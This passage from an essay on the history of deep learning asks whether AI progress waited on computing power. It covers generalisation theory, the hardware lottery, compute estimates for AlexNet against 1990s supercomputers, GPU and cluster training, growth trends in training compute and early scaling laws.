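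None of these changes needed a powerful machine to run, and a rectified unit takes even less computation than a sigmoid. A laboratory in 1990 could have used most of them, if it had known to. But researchers find such methods largely by trial and error, as Simon and colleagues point out, and each trial on a deep network takes a lot of computation. Moravec made the same complaint in 1976, and it seems to deserve more weight than the usual argument that the methods were finished and only lacked machines to run on.

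### A recipe and a prediction

Backpropagation is a procedure for training a network, not a way to predict how large the network should be or how well it will handle new cases. Rosenblatt wanted a theory that could make such predictions, and wrote in 1958 that it was possible to predict a perceptron's learning curves from the properties of its parts. Nobody had a comparable theory for networks with hidden layers.

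The universal approximation theorems did not fill this gap. They guarantee that a good network exists, but not that training will find it or that a network fitted to some examples will be right about others. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed how much this leaves out by training several networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The results below are for training without the usual safeguards against memorising.

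| Network | Parameters | Correct on training images | Correct on new images | Correct on new images after training on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| Three plain hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 10.48% |
| One plain hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 10.61% |

All three networks fit the training images perfectly, but the one that the approximation theorems apply to most directly did worst on new images. The convolutional network did far better with a similar number of parameters. Fukushima's 1980 design therefore helped much more here than the 1989 theorems, which gave no reason to prefer a convolutional network.

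The last column comes from the paper's main experiment. Zhang and colleagues gave every training image a random label, so that a frog might be labeled a truck, and retrained the networks. The labels now had no relation to the images, and the networks did no better than guessing on new images. Yet Inception fitted all the random labels, with the same settings and only slightly more training time. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, it fitted 95.2 percent of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

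This was a problem for the standard theory of learning, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had founded by 1971. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that the theory guarantees similar errors on old and new examples if the method chooses from a simple enough set of models. A network that can memorise random labels does not meet this condition, so the guarantee does not apply to it, though the theory does not imply that it must fail. But statisticians commonly took a perfect fit as a warning sign, so anyone who followed the theory in the 1990s had good reason to avoid the large networks that later worked.

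### What theory has added since

Some researchers think the puzzle was never as deep as it looked. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that other frameworks, some decades old, already explain these results. He reproduces several of the results with much simpler models, including a degree-150 polynomial that can fit pure noise but still describes structured data reasonably well. His approach is to allow complicated solutions but penalise them, so that the model uses its extra flexibility only when the data require it.

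One of the bounds he discusses depends on how far a trained network can be compressed. If $\hat{R}$ is its error rate on $n$ training examples and $C$ is its compressed size in bits, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its expected error rate $R$ on new examples satisfies

$$R \le \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{C \ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Suppose a network fits 50,000 examples perfectly and compresses to 8,000 bits. With $\delta = 0.05$, its error rate on new examples is at most about 24 percent. If the same network took up 53 million bits, roughly the size of Inception's uncompressed parameters, the bound would be about 1,900 percent, which is useless. A network that has memorised random labels should compress badly, so this approach can distinguish the cases that the older theory could not.

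However, the calculation needs the compressed size of the finished network, so it can support a result only after training and can't predict it beforehand. It also doesn't explain why training tends to find networks that compress well. Sterkenburg and colleagues criticise explanations of this kind more generally. They argue that a single model's apparent simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and say they know of no theorem linking such simplicity to success on new cases. Wilson's inequality is a theorem, which weakens the objection. But someone still has to choose the description language before seeing the data, and the inequality doesn't explain why a particular choice should suit photographs or English.

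Theorists have firmer results for simpler models. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that mathematicians have worked out explicit conditions under which a perfect fit does almost no harm in linear regression with more parameters than examples. For real networks, Simon and colleagues describe a few predictions that engineers can use. For example, the best learning rate normally changes as a network gets wider, but theorists worked out how to rescale the network so that the best rate stays nearly constant. A team can then find good settings on a small model and apply them to a large one.

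The same survey lists basic questions that remain open. Scaling laws describe how error falls as models grow, but no one can reliably derive their exponents from theory in advance. Nor can anyone fully explain why Adam trains language models better than simpler methods do. Simon and colleagues are optimistic about the field, yet they write that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning." So when the computers of the 2010s arrived, the field had a set of recipes rather than a finished science, and engineers improved those recipes mostly by experiment.

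### The advantage of hindsight

To say that the theory was ready, one must also know which theory to look at. According to Communications of the ACM, genetic algorithms, insect-like robots, networks of probabilities and simulated evolution all attracted researchers in the 1990s. In a 1996 textbook, the philosopher Andy Clark listed artificial life as one of three main approaches to AI, alongside symbolic reasoning and neural networks. Had artificial life succeeded on the machines of 2012, people might now say that its theory had been waiting for computing power since the 1980s.

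IBM's work on speech recognition is a much clearer example than neural networks of a method held back by slow machines. By 1984 the company had a statistical system that could reliably transcribe words from a vocabulary of 5,000, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. This is the kind of slow demonstration that McCarthy had asked Moravec for. By the end of the 1990s, the same basic approach was producing usable dictation on home computers. The case probably gets less attention because neural networks later replaced the method.

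The objection weakens the claim that the old theory was recognisably right. It matters much less to the claim that more computing power was necessary, because researchers can measure how much computation an old method needs regardless of why they remember it.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) asks whether the ideas that succeeded were the best ones. She says an idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, "and not because the idea is superior to alternative research directions". Neural networks are her main example. Ordinary processors handled long sequences of varied instructions well, but neural networks ran much better on GPUs, which manufacturers had developed for video games. Software mattered too, because AI researchers in the 1980s favoured languages such as Lisp, which handled symbols better than large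 tables of numbers.

This improves on the simple argument about computing power because it explains why decades of faster processors did so little for neural networks. It also makes the length of the delay look less certain. Hooker dates the invention of backpropagation to 1963, with rediscoveries in 1976 and 1988. The delay before the image-recognition network AlexNet succeeded on GPUs in 2012 was about half a century if counted from 1963, but 26 years if counted from the 1986 *Nature* paper.

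"Lottery" overstates the role of luck, though. Bell Labs worked on special chips for neural networks long before GPUs became standard, and Google later designed its own. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues more generally that researchers can influence hardware as well as adapt to it. The success of neural networks on GPUs gave chip makers a reason to design for them, so the fit between chips and neural networks is now largely deliberate.

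That fit may still exclude good ideas. Hooker's example is capsule networks, which Hinton and colleagues designed to track how an object's parts relate to each other. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but slow down badly on chips built to multiply large tables of numbers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar worry about text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage instead of adding one token at a time. This example is weaker because many text diffusion models are Transformers.

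Hooker admits that it is hard to know what would have happened with different hardware, and the available comparisons offer limited help. Simon and colleagues report that convolutional networks and Transformers perform about equally well on images when they have the same computation, data and training methods, which suggests that the choice between designs can matter less than their supporters think. But both designs run well on GPUs, and nobody has spent comparable sums on a method that doesn't. We therefore know that neural networks could use the computation that became available, but not whether another approach would have needed as much.

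## How far short did earlier computers fall, and what closed the gap?

AlexNet, the image classifier that brought neural networks back into favour in 2012, is useful for judging older computers because its developers published enough detail for others to estimate its training compute. OpenAI estimated it in two ways for *AI and compute* (2018), its analysis of how much computation well-known AI systems had used.

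One way is to count the arithmetic. To classify an image, AlexNet performs about 0.75 billion multiplications, each with an addition. That makes 1.5 billion FLOP for the forward pass, and the backward pass takes about twice as much again. Training went through 1.2 million images 90 times, so the total is

$$(0.75 \times 10^9) \times 2 \times 3 \times (1.2 \times 10^6) \times 90 \approx 4.9 \times 10^{17}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

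(OpenAI gives 4.7, probably because it rounded the inputs for print.) The other way is to start from the hardware. Training took five to six days on two GPUs, each with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s, and OpenAI assumed that they ran at a third of that peak. Over 5.5 days, or 475,200 seconds, they would have performed

$$2 \times (1.58 \times 10^{12}) \times 475{,}200 \times 0.33 \approx 5.0 \times 10^{17}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

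OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three, so the close agreement is partly luck. Rounding to $5 \times 10^{17}$ is good enough here, since the machines differ by factors of thousands.

### Sixteen thousand years or five days

A good workstation of the late 1980s ran at about a million FLOP/s. Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs trained its 1989 digit-reading network on one for three days, using at most $2.6 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP. Training AlexNet took about two million times as much. The biggest computers came far closer, as the table shows, assuming each could keep up its benchmark speed throughout.

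| Machine | FLOP/s | Time to train AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Workstation, late 1980s | 1 million | about 16,000 years |
| Cray X-MP supercomputer, 1988 benchmark | 480 million | about 33 years |
| Two linked Intel Paragons, December 1995 | 281 billion | about 3 weeks |
| ASCI Red, 1997 | 1.07 trillion | about 5.4 days |

ASCI Red was the first computer to exceed a trillion FLOP/s and was the fastest in the world for three years, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000*. Intel built it for the US Department of Energy, which wanted to simulate nuclear weapons instead of testing them underground. Sandia National Laboratories' press release on the first successful run, *Sandia Putting Expertise in Advanced Software Applications into Teraflops Supercomputer*, puts the contract at \$55 million and the full system at 9,072 processors in 76 cabinets.

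The estimate of 5.4 days is too low, because it relies on a benchmark of solving linear equations, a task that suits supercomputers well. OpenAI assumes that ordinary processors train neural networks at about 17 percent of their peak speed. ASCI Red's peak was about 1.8 trillion FLOP/s, so training AlexNet at 17 percent of that speed would have taken about 19 days.

The price was a bigger obstacle. ASCI Red ran for eight years, until 2005, and its contract works out to about \$130,000 a week before electricity and staff. A large laboratory could perhaps have paid for one training run, but one run was not enough. AlexNet's developers, for example, had to train other versions to learn that removing any of its convolutional layers made the results worse. In 1997 nobody had good evidence that any version would work.

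The machine's design was also poorly suited to training AlexNet. AlexNet's training program adjusted the weights after every 128 images, and each adjustment depended on the one before. If each processor had taken one image at a time, only 128 of the 7,264 that ran the benchmark would have had work, and training would have taken about ten months. To use the rest, programmers would have had to divide the network itself among thousands of processors or find a way to train on far larger groups of images. So by the late 1990s a fast enough computer existed, but it was too expensive for neural network researchers and its design did not suit their work.

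Danny Hillis had tried to provide the right kind of computer more than a decade earlier. His company, Thinking Machines, founded in 1983, sold the Connection Machine, a computer with many simple processors that he had designed with neural networks in mind. In a 2016 interview, Web of Stories' *Proving Amdahl's Law wrong*, he recalled that some people did use it for neural networks, but that it was "thousands of times too slow to really make it work". Most customers wanted it for other things, such as looking for oil and designing aeroplanes. He said he had been off by "a factor of a thousand, maybe a million". AlexNet took 5.5 days to train on two GPUs, so it would have taken 15 years on a machine a thousand times slower and 15,000 years on one a million times slower. These estimates are very loose, but even 15 years would have ruled out AlexNet.

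### Why graphics cards suited neural networks

GPUs devote more of their circuitry to arithmetic than ordinary processors do, and less to handling varied instructions and keeping data nearby. This suits the training of neural networks, which consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, a task made up of thousands of independent calculations.

But the cards were hard to use for anything except graphics. Until 2007, programmers had to write their calculations as drawing operations. Nvidia then released CUDA, which let them write ordinary programs for its cards. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, hoped that scientists would use CUDA for work such as weather simulation and was not thinking about neural networks. Downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and fell for the next three years. The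 difficulty of using the cards without such software is a reason to count software as part of the missing computing power, as LeCun does in *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019), where he writes that both hardware and software tools have greatly influenced research on neural networks.

In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng measured how much graphics cards helped. They trained deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time from unlabelled examples, on an Nvidia GTX 280 and on the same computer's dual-core processor. The card had 240 small cores, but moving data onto it was slow. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers took about 20 milliseconds, and arithmetic took only 0.5 percent of that time. Raina and colleagues therefore kept all the network's parameters on the card and sent it the training examples in large batches.

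For a network with about 590,000 weights, the graphics card was 13 times faster than the processor. For one with 45 million, it was 73 times faster, and a million examples took 29 minutes instead of 35 hours. The advantage grew with the size of the network because larger multiplications keep more of the card's cores busy. The card was only about ten times faster for a design in which each unit received input from a small patch of the image, because this breaks the work into many small multiplications. Still, a network of this kind with about 100 million parameters trained in around a day instead of several weeks. Comparable published networks had 1.6 million to 3.8 million parameters.

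### Plain backpropagation, given enough time

Deep networks trained with plain backpropagation had a poor reputation. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether such networks really don't work or "just need more training time". Using the same model of card as Raina and colleagues, they trained networks with two to nine hidden layers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

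Their best network had five hidden layers and 12.1 million weights. It misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35 percent. The previous record, set by a more complicated method, was 0.39 percent. Training took 114.5 hours on the graphics card, which ran backpropagation about 40 times faster than the computer's main processor. The main processor would have needed roughly half a year.

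This is the best early evidence for the necessity claim, because an old method beat its rivals once somebody could run it for long enough. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". But they also used a newer technique, elastic distortion, published in 2003. Before every pass through the data, the program stretched, rotated and distorted all the training images, so the network was hardly ever trained on the same image twice.

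The network with nine hidden layers trained well despite the vanishing gradient, partly because of the function at the end of each unit. This function, $1.7159\tanh(0.6666x)$, has a slope of about 1.14 at zero, compared with 0.25 for the sigmoid, so error signals shrank much more slowly on their way back through the layers. The network's error rate of 0.44 percent was still a little worse than the best network's, although it also had fewer weights.

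Training involved more than $10^{15}$ weight adjustments, which at 6 FLOP each required at least $6 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP. A workstation of the late 1980s would have needed about 190 years, whereas ASCI Red was fast enough to finish in a few hours. But the program adjusted the weights after every image, which left very little work to divide among thousands of processors. Cireşan and colleagues ruled out computer clusters for a related reason, the delays in sending messages between machines, so one fast device suited them better than many slow ones.

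### AlexNet

AlexNet applied the same hardware to a much harder task. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The network learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories from 1.2 million labelled examples in ImageNet, a collection available only since 2009. It had eight layers and 60 million parameters. According to Understanding AI, a document-reading network that LeCun described in 1998 had a broadly similar design but only 60,000 parameters.

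Krizhevsky and colleagues trained the network on two GTX 580s, graphics cards that Nvidia sold to gamers. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so they split each layer's units evenly between the cards. To save time, the cards exchanged results only at certain layers. The two-card network made fewer errors and trained slightly faster than a one-card network with half as many filters in each convolutional layer.

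In the 2012 ImageNet competition, an entry counted as wrong if the correct label was not among its five best guesses. A variant of AlexNet was wrong on 15.3 percent of the test images, and the runner-up on 26.2 percent. (The winning entry may have taken more than $5 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, because OpenAI's estimate covers a single network and ignores any combination of several.)

By this point, computation was the limiting input. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that the size of their network was limited mainly by the cards' memory and by how long they were willing to wait, and that their experiments suggested faster GPUs and bigger datasets would improve the results. But better methods had already got more out of the hardware. Rectified linear units made training several times faster than the older S-shaped functions, and the team write that they could not have experimented with such large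 networks otherwise. If "several" means four, training with the older functions would have taken about three weeks instead of five or six days. They used some of the time saved for dropout, which roughly doubled the number of training steps but prevented the network from memorising its examples.

At a third of their peak speed, the two cards together delivered about a trillion FLOP/s, almost exactly ASCI Red's benchmark speed. The cards cost a few hundred dollars each, whereas reaching that speed 15 years earlier had required a \$55 million government project.

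The timing claim depends on when enough computing power became affordable, which may have been before the method succeeded in 2012. Raina and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate. Their method uses each weight about five times per example, or 10 FLOP, so 45 million weights and a million examples come to $4.5 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP. The card finished in 29 minutes, at about 260 billion FLOP/s. At that rate AlexNet's training would have taken about 22 days on one card, or less on two if the network had fitted into their 1 gigabyte of memory each. So a graduate student could have had the necessary speed by about 2009, roughly three years before the method succeeded. That delay is short enough to support the claim, but the labelled images also arrived in 2009, so it is hard to tell whether a lack of speed or a lack of data had held the method back.

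### A thousand machines, or three

Google tried a different approach at about the same time, using many ordinary processors. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained a network with a billion parameters for three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. They trained it without labels to reconstruct images, using one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos.

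They then checked whether any single unit had become a face detector. The best one told faces from other images with 81.7 percent accuracy. Always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8 percent. When they retrained the network without pictures containing faces, the best unit's accuracy dropped to 72.5 percent. Another unit responded to cats, which made the experiment famous. With further training on labelled images, the network sorted images into ImageNet's full 22,000 categories with 15.8 percent accuracy, a relative improvement of 70 percent on the previous best.

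Le and colleagues suspected that earlier networks had found only simple features such as edges partly because training took so long. Researchers had been shrinking their networks and datasets to get results in a reasonable time. Moravec had made the same complaint in 1976, but Le and colleagues had the machines to test it.

The experiment soon needed far fewer than 1,000 machines. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (COTS means "commodity off-the-shelf"), Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) used GPUs and fast connections between machines to train a 1.8-billion-parameter network very similar to Google's. They report that three machines with four GPUs each could train a network the size of Google's in a couple of days. Their best face detector scored 88 percent on a comparable test. They described Google's equipment as "cloud-like" and thought it was beyond the means of most researchers.

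Coates and colleagues also used 16 machines and 64 GPUs to train a network of 11.2 billion parameters in about three days, but accuracy fell from 88.2 to 86.5 percent on faces, from 80.2 to 74.5 percent on upper bodies and from 73.0 to 69.4 percent on cats. They admitted that they had not found a combination of method and design that made good use of the extra size. This counts against the sufficiency claim, at least for that method, because they had enough computing power to train the larger network and the results still did not improve.

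### How many processors train one model

In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, every processor holds a complete copy of the model and works on different examples. Suppose four GPUs take 32 images each. Every GPU works out how it would change each weight, the system averages the four sets of changes, and all the copies apply the average. The result is the same as if one GPU had processed all 128 images, apart from small rounding differences.

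The averaging is slow because every GPU has to send out a number for every weight. Coates and colleagues give the example of a network with 250 million parameters, which takes up 1 gigabyte. Copying it to another machine over an ordinary office network took at least 8 seconds, while computing the changes took only milliseconds per image. If each image takes 5 milliseconds and a GPU handles 96 of them between exchanges, it calculates for 0.48 seconds and then waits for 8, so it spends 94 percent of its time waiting. Coates and colleagues instead used InfiniBand, a supercomputer network that could carry up to 56 gigabits per second. At that speed the copy takes about 0.14 seconds, and the GPU spends 23 percent of its time waiting.

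Google reduced the waiting in another way. Le and colleagues ran five copies of their model. Each copy sent its changes to a group of central machines, called parameter servers, and collected the latest weights from them without waiting for the other four. A slow machine then delayed only its own copy, but a copy could calculate its changes from weights that the others had since updated.

Another remedy is to process more images between exchanges, which also keeps more processors busy but changes the weights less often. With 128 images at a time, one pass through ImageNet's 1.2 million training images adjusts AlexNet's weights about 9,400 times, compared with fewer than 40 times with 32,000 images. Each adjustment must then be much larger, which can make training unstable. By 2017 researchers had found that setting the size of the adjustments separately for each layer kept training stable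 at that scale, and they could train AlexNet in 11 minutes. Without this improvement in method, most of the extra processors would have stood idle.

Data parallelism fails when the model is too big for one processor's memory. Model parallelism instead gives each processor only part of the network. Google spread each of its five copies over 169 machines. Coates and colleagues divided the images, so that with four GPUs, each would handle one quarter of every image and the units that take input from it. Units near a border need values from the neighbouring quarter, so the GPUs have to exchange these at every layer, in both the forward and backward passes. They send less data in total than if they exchanged every weight, but they must stop to exchange data much more often.

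Computer scientists had long known a general form of this problem. Amdahl's law says that if a fraction $p$ of a job can run in parallel on $n$ processors, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}.$$

Under Amdahl's law, if 99 percent of the work runs in parallel, 1,000 processors make the job only 91 times faster, and adding more can never make it more than 100 times faster. Hillis recalled that people dismissed the Connection Machine on these grounds for years. He answered that the law assumes a job of fixed size, while people with bigger machines take on bigger problems, in which the parallel part grows. Sandia demonstrated this in 1988 with a thousandfold speed-up on three engineering problems, using 1,024 processors.

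The same is true of neural networks. Coates and colleagues found that going from a few GPUs to 64 did little for a network of 185 million parameters but worked well for one of 11.2 billion. A small network would therefore waste most of a very big cluster. Hillis's answer has a limit, though, because training is a sequence of steps, and each step must finish before the next can start, however many processors there are.

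### From AlexNet's two cards to Colossus 2

The equipment that trained AlexNet was inadequate for the language models that followed. Training GPT-3 took more than 600,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet, so the two graphics cards used in 2012 would have needed about 9,500 years for it, nearly as long as a 1980s workstation would have needed to train AlexNet. The cards also had too little memory. At two bytes each, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes, so the finished weights alone would have filled more than 100 such cards.

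Developers moved to larger groups of chips in stages. *AI and compute* reports that most major results between 2012 and 2014 used one to eight GPUs, and that large-scale results in the next two years used 10 to 100. Adding more GPUs brought little benefit until methods such as training on larger batches of examples made them useful. According to the research group Epoch AI, a 2016 Google project that searched automatically for good network designs used 800 GPUs, and Meta's 2024 language model Llama 3.1 405B used 16,384 of Nvidia's much faster H100 chips.

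The machine that best fits the popular story about the cloud came in between. In May 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer that it had built for OpenAI inside Azure, its cloud service, with more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 GPUs. Each GPU server had a network connection of 400 gigabits per second, about seven times as fast as the one Coates and colleagues had used. According to OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the model was trained on part of a high-bandwidth cluster provided by Microsoft. The developers split the model across GPUs, both by layer and within individual matrix multiplications.

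The largest known AI data centre in November 2026 is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceX's AI division. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts its computing capacity at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips. One H100 has a peak speed of about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s at the precision common in training, so the whole site could reach about $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s. At a third of that speed, it would take about ten minutes to perform as many operations as GPT-3's training required. No real training run could go that fast, since the steps have to follow one another, but the figure shows how far hardware has advanced in six years. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2 by January 2028.

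A site's capacity is only an upper limit on the computing power used to train one model, since owners can also use the chips to run smaller experiments and answer users' requests. Comparing AlexNet's two cards directly with 1.5 million H100-equivalents therefore exaggerates how much single training runs have grown.

### Did AI need the cloud?

The 2012 breakthrough, AlexNet, did not need cloud-scale computing. It trained on two consumer graphics cards, and the digit-reading network of 2010 trained on one. Google also produced an impressive result in 2012 using 16,000 processor cores, but a few machines with graphics cards could soon do the same work. Internet companies probably contributed more to AlexNet's data than to its computing power. The makers of ImageNet, the collection of pictures it trained on, found the pictures with Google's image search and hired people to check them through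 Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks.

The cloud of that period was also badly suited to training neural networks. Cringely gave Google's MapReduce much of the credit for AI's revival, but MapReduce works best when each machine can work on its own share of the data for a long time. Raina and colleagues pointed out that this did not fit their training methods, which took many small, dependent steps. Computers that share such steps can spend most of their time waiting for each other. Coates and colleagues used MapReduce on an ordinary network as their example of what would be too slow.

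Large language models, by contrast, did need cloud-scale computing, because no single chip could hold GPT-3 or train it within a human lifetime. They needed thousands of GPUs on a very fast network, with software to coordinate them. This equipment looks more like a supercomputer than like the cloud of 2010, and cloud companies were not the only ones who could build it. China's Sunway TaihuLight, the fastest supercomputer of 2017, could perform about $2 \times 10^{17}$ operations a second. At full speed, it would have done the computation used to train GPT-3 in 18 days. As with ASCI Red twenty years earlier, a government owned a machine with enough raw speed before anyone used that much computing power for a neural network.

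Cloud companies had some advantages. They already ran huge data centres for other purposes, knew how to keep a job going when individual machines failed, and had customers who could help pay for the chips. Google's parameter servers came out of that experience.

The technical case for rented access is weak, since Google and Meta trained large models on their own machines, and Colossus 2 belongs to a company that develops its own models. Renting did affect who could take part and how soon. OpenAI could train GPT-3 without first building a data centre, and a small company can rent a few hundred GPUs for a week that it could never afford to buy. For the largest projects, the time saved may matter as much as the money, since Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

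## What does the growth of training compute show?

Researchers have estimated the training compute of more than a hundred AI systems, including AlexNet and GPT-3. These estimates rise so steeply over time that growth in compute can look like a full explanation of AI's progress. People often cite them together with scaling laws, but only the scaling laws come from controlled experiments, in which researchers train many versions of the same model with different amounts of compute and measure how the error changes.

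### Estimating compute from outside

The two methods OpenAI used for AlexNet, counting the arithmetic and working back from the hardware, agree fairly well on other systems whose developers published enough detail. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an edition of *AI and compute* with older systems added, applies both to the speech recogniser Deep Speech 2. Counting gives $2.6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, and working back from the hardware gives $2.1 \times 10^{19}$.

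For many recent systems, outsiders can't calculate training compute from the model's size because the developer has not published it. They have to estimate it from the number of chips, the training time and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieved. Suppose an analyst believes that a model trained for 60 to 120 days on 15,000 to 30,000 chips, each with a peak speed of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, at 30 to 50 percent utilisation. The lowest values give $2.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and the highest give $1.6 \times 10^{26}$, nearly seven times as much.

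Estimates of training compute can be wrong because companies do not always disclose details of their hardware. Rahman notes in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* that Google did not report precise details of the chips behind Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that training took $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for that model and $2 \times 10^{25}$ for OpenAI's GPT-4. A sevenfold error would move a model by a little over a year on a curve that rises fivefold a year. An error of that size makes comparisons between rival companies unreliable but hardly affects a trend over a decade.

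The estimates also usually omit the experimental runs that, according to Epoch AI, developers do to prepare for the final training run. If Moravec was right that slow machines hold back research mainly by making trials take longer, the estimates leave out some of the computation that matters most.

### Seventy years of training runs

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published OpenAI's curve in 2018. They chose well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time, and found a 300,000-fold increase in training compute between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues collected data on 123 systems and found slower growth. Epoch AI has since extended the series, most recently in its November 2026 dashboard.

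| Period | Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | 19 milestone systems | 21.3 months | 1.5-fold | Sevilla and colleagues |
| 2012–2018 | 15 prominent systems | 3.4 months | about 10-fold | OpenAI |
| 2010–2022 | 72 milestone systems of ordinary size | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold | Sevilla and colleagues |
| 2015–2022 | 16 unusually large systems | 9.9 months | 2.3-fold | Sevilla and colleagues |
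| 2020–2026 | Leading language models | 5.2 months | 5-fold | Epoch AI |

The disagreement about the 2010s comes largely from a few huge systems. Amodei and Hernandez fitted a single trend that ended with AlphaGo Zero. Sevilla and colleagues treated such systems as a separate group, which they admit they chose by intuition and justified afterwards. Later estimates also depend on whether such systems are included. Epoch AI found that the compute of the ten largest models grew 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and May 2024, but only 3.3-fold if the analysis included AlphaGo Zero and a sister program, two Go programs that spent most of their compute on simulating games.

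The recent figure is steadier. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold for the yearly growth since 2020. The total increase among the five largest language models is about 10,000-fold, which a fivefold yearly rise produces in a little under six years. The largest known run in Epoch AI's mid-2026 summary was that of Grok 4, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, or 1,600 times GPT-3's. (The 10,000-fold figure describes a trend through several models, so it need not match the ratio between any two.)

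The oldest part of the series seems to contradict Moravec, who said that the computing power available to AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. If training compute doubled every 21.3 months, it would have grown about 120,000-fold in those thirty years, close to his figure for computing in general. OpenAI also found that the booms and slumps in AI funding had little effect on the trend. Both accounts may be right, because Moravec described the machines that ordinary AI researchers had, while the series follows a few learning systems later considered important. The early points in the series are also rough, since OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude when estimating compute for systems from before 2012.

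### More chips, better chips and longer runs

Epoch AI estimated that, for the largest models since 2018, the number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, training time 1.53-fold and speed per chip 1.41-fold. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 41 percent of the growth, longer runs for 33 percent and faster chips for 27 percent. The three rates multiply to about 3.6, somewhat less than the 4.2-fold annual growth in training compute for the same models, because the data on some models are incomplete. Utilisation seems to have risen by about a tenth each year, but Epoch AI left it out because it had estimates for only 22 models.

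So better chips contributed least, although they are what most people mean when they say that computers caught up with AI. Epoch AI's cost figures support this, with the cost of training leading models rising 3.5-fold a year while their compute rises fivefold. A dollar therefore buys about 1.4 times as much training compute each year, and higher spending accounts for nearly four fifths of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

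Run length can't keep growing at this rate, because a developer who commits to a long run misses improvements that arrive in the meantime. Suppose a company wants a model ready by a certain date and must choose its chips and methods when training starts. A longer run performs more operations, but an earlier start means worse chips and methods. If these improve together at a continuous rate $g$ per year, the effective compute of a run lasting $t$ years is proportional to

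$$t\,e^{-gt},$$

which is highest at $t = 1/g$. Epoch AI assumes that better methods triple what a given amount of compute can achieve each year, and that better hardware adds a factor of 1.35. Then

$$g = \ln 3 + \ln 1.35 \approx 1.40, \qquad t = \frac{1}{1.40} \approx 0.715\ \text{years},$$

or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's own result. Training time for leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects it to reach the limit around 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

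The limit is soft. By the same formula, a year-long run would still achieve 94 percent of the best possible effective compute, while a two-year run would achieve less than half. Developers may also be able to add new chips partway through a run. But if runs stopped getting longer, yearly growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, unless something else, such as chip purchases, grew faster.

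### What ten times the compute buys

Growth in compute would matter little if it didn't improve models. Researchers measure a language model's improvement by the fall in its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. If the model assigned probability $p$ to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is $-\ln p$, and its overall loss is the average over many tokens. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-2}$, or about 14 percent.

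Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell steadily as compute grew, provided that the model had a suitable size and enough text. Over eight orders of magnitude, the results followed a power law:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050},$$

where $C_c$ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.050} \approx 0.89$, an 11 percent reduction, whatever the starting point. On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line. The returns are poor in absolute terms, since halving the loss takes $2^{20}$, or about a million, times the compute.

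Within wide limits, the model's proportions had little effect on its loss. A network with six very wide layers and one with 48 narrower layers had losses within 3 percent of each other. The type of network did matter, as LSTMs, the 1997 design, predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as Transformers of the same size but did worse on later ones. A scaling law therefore describes one method, and another method can have a different curve.

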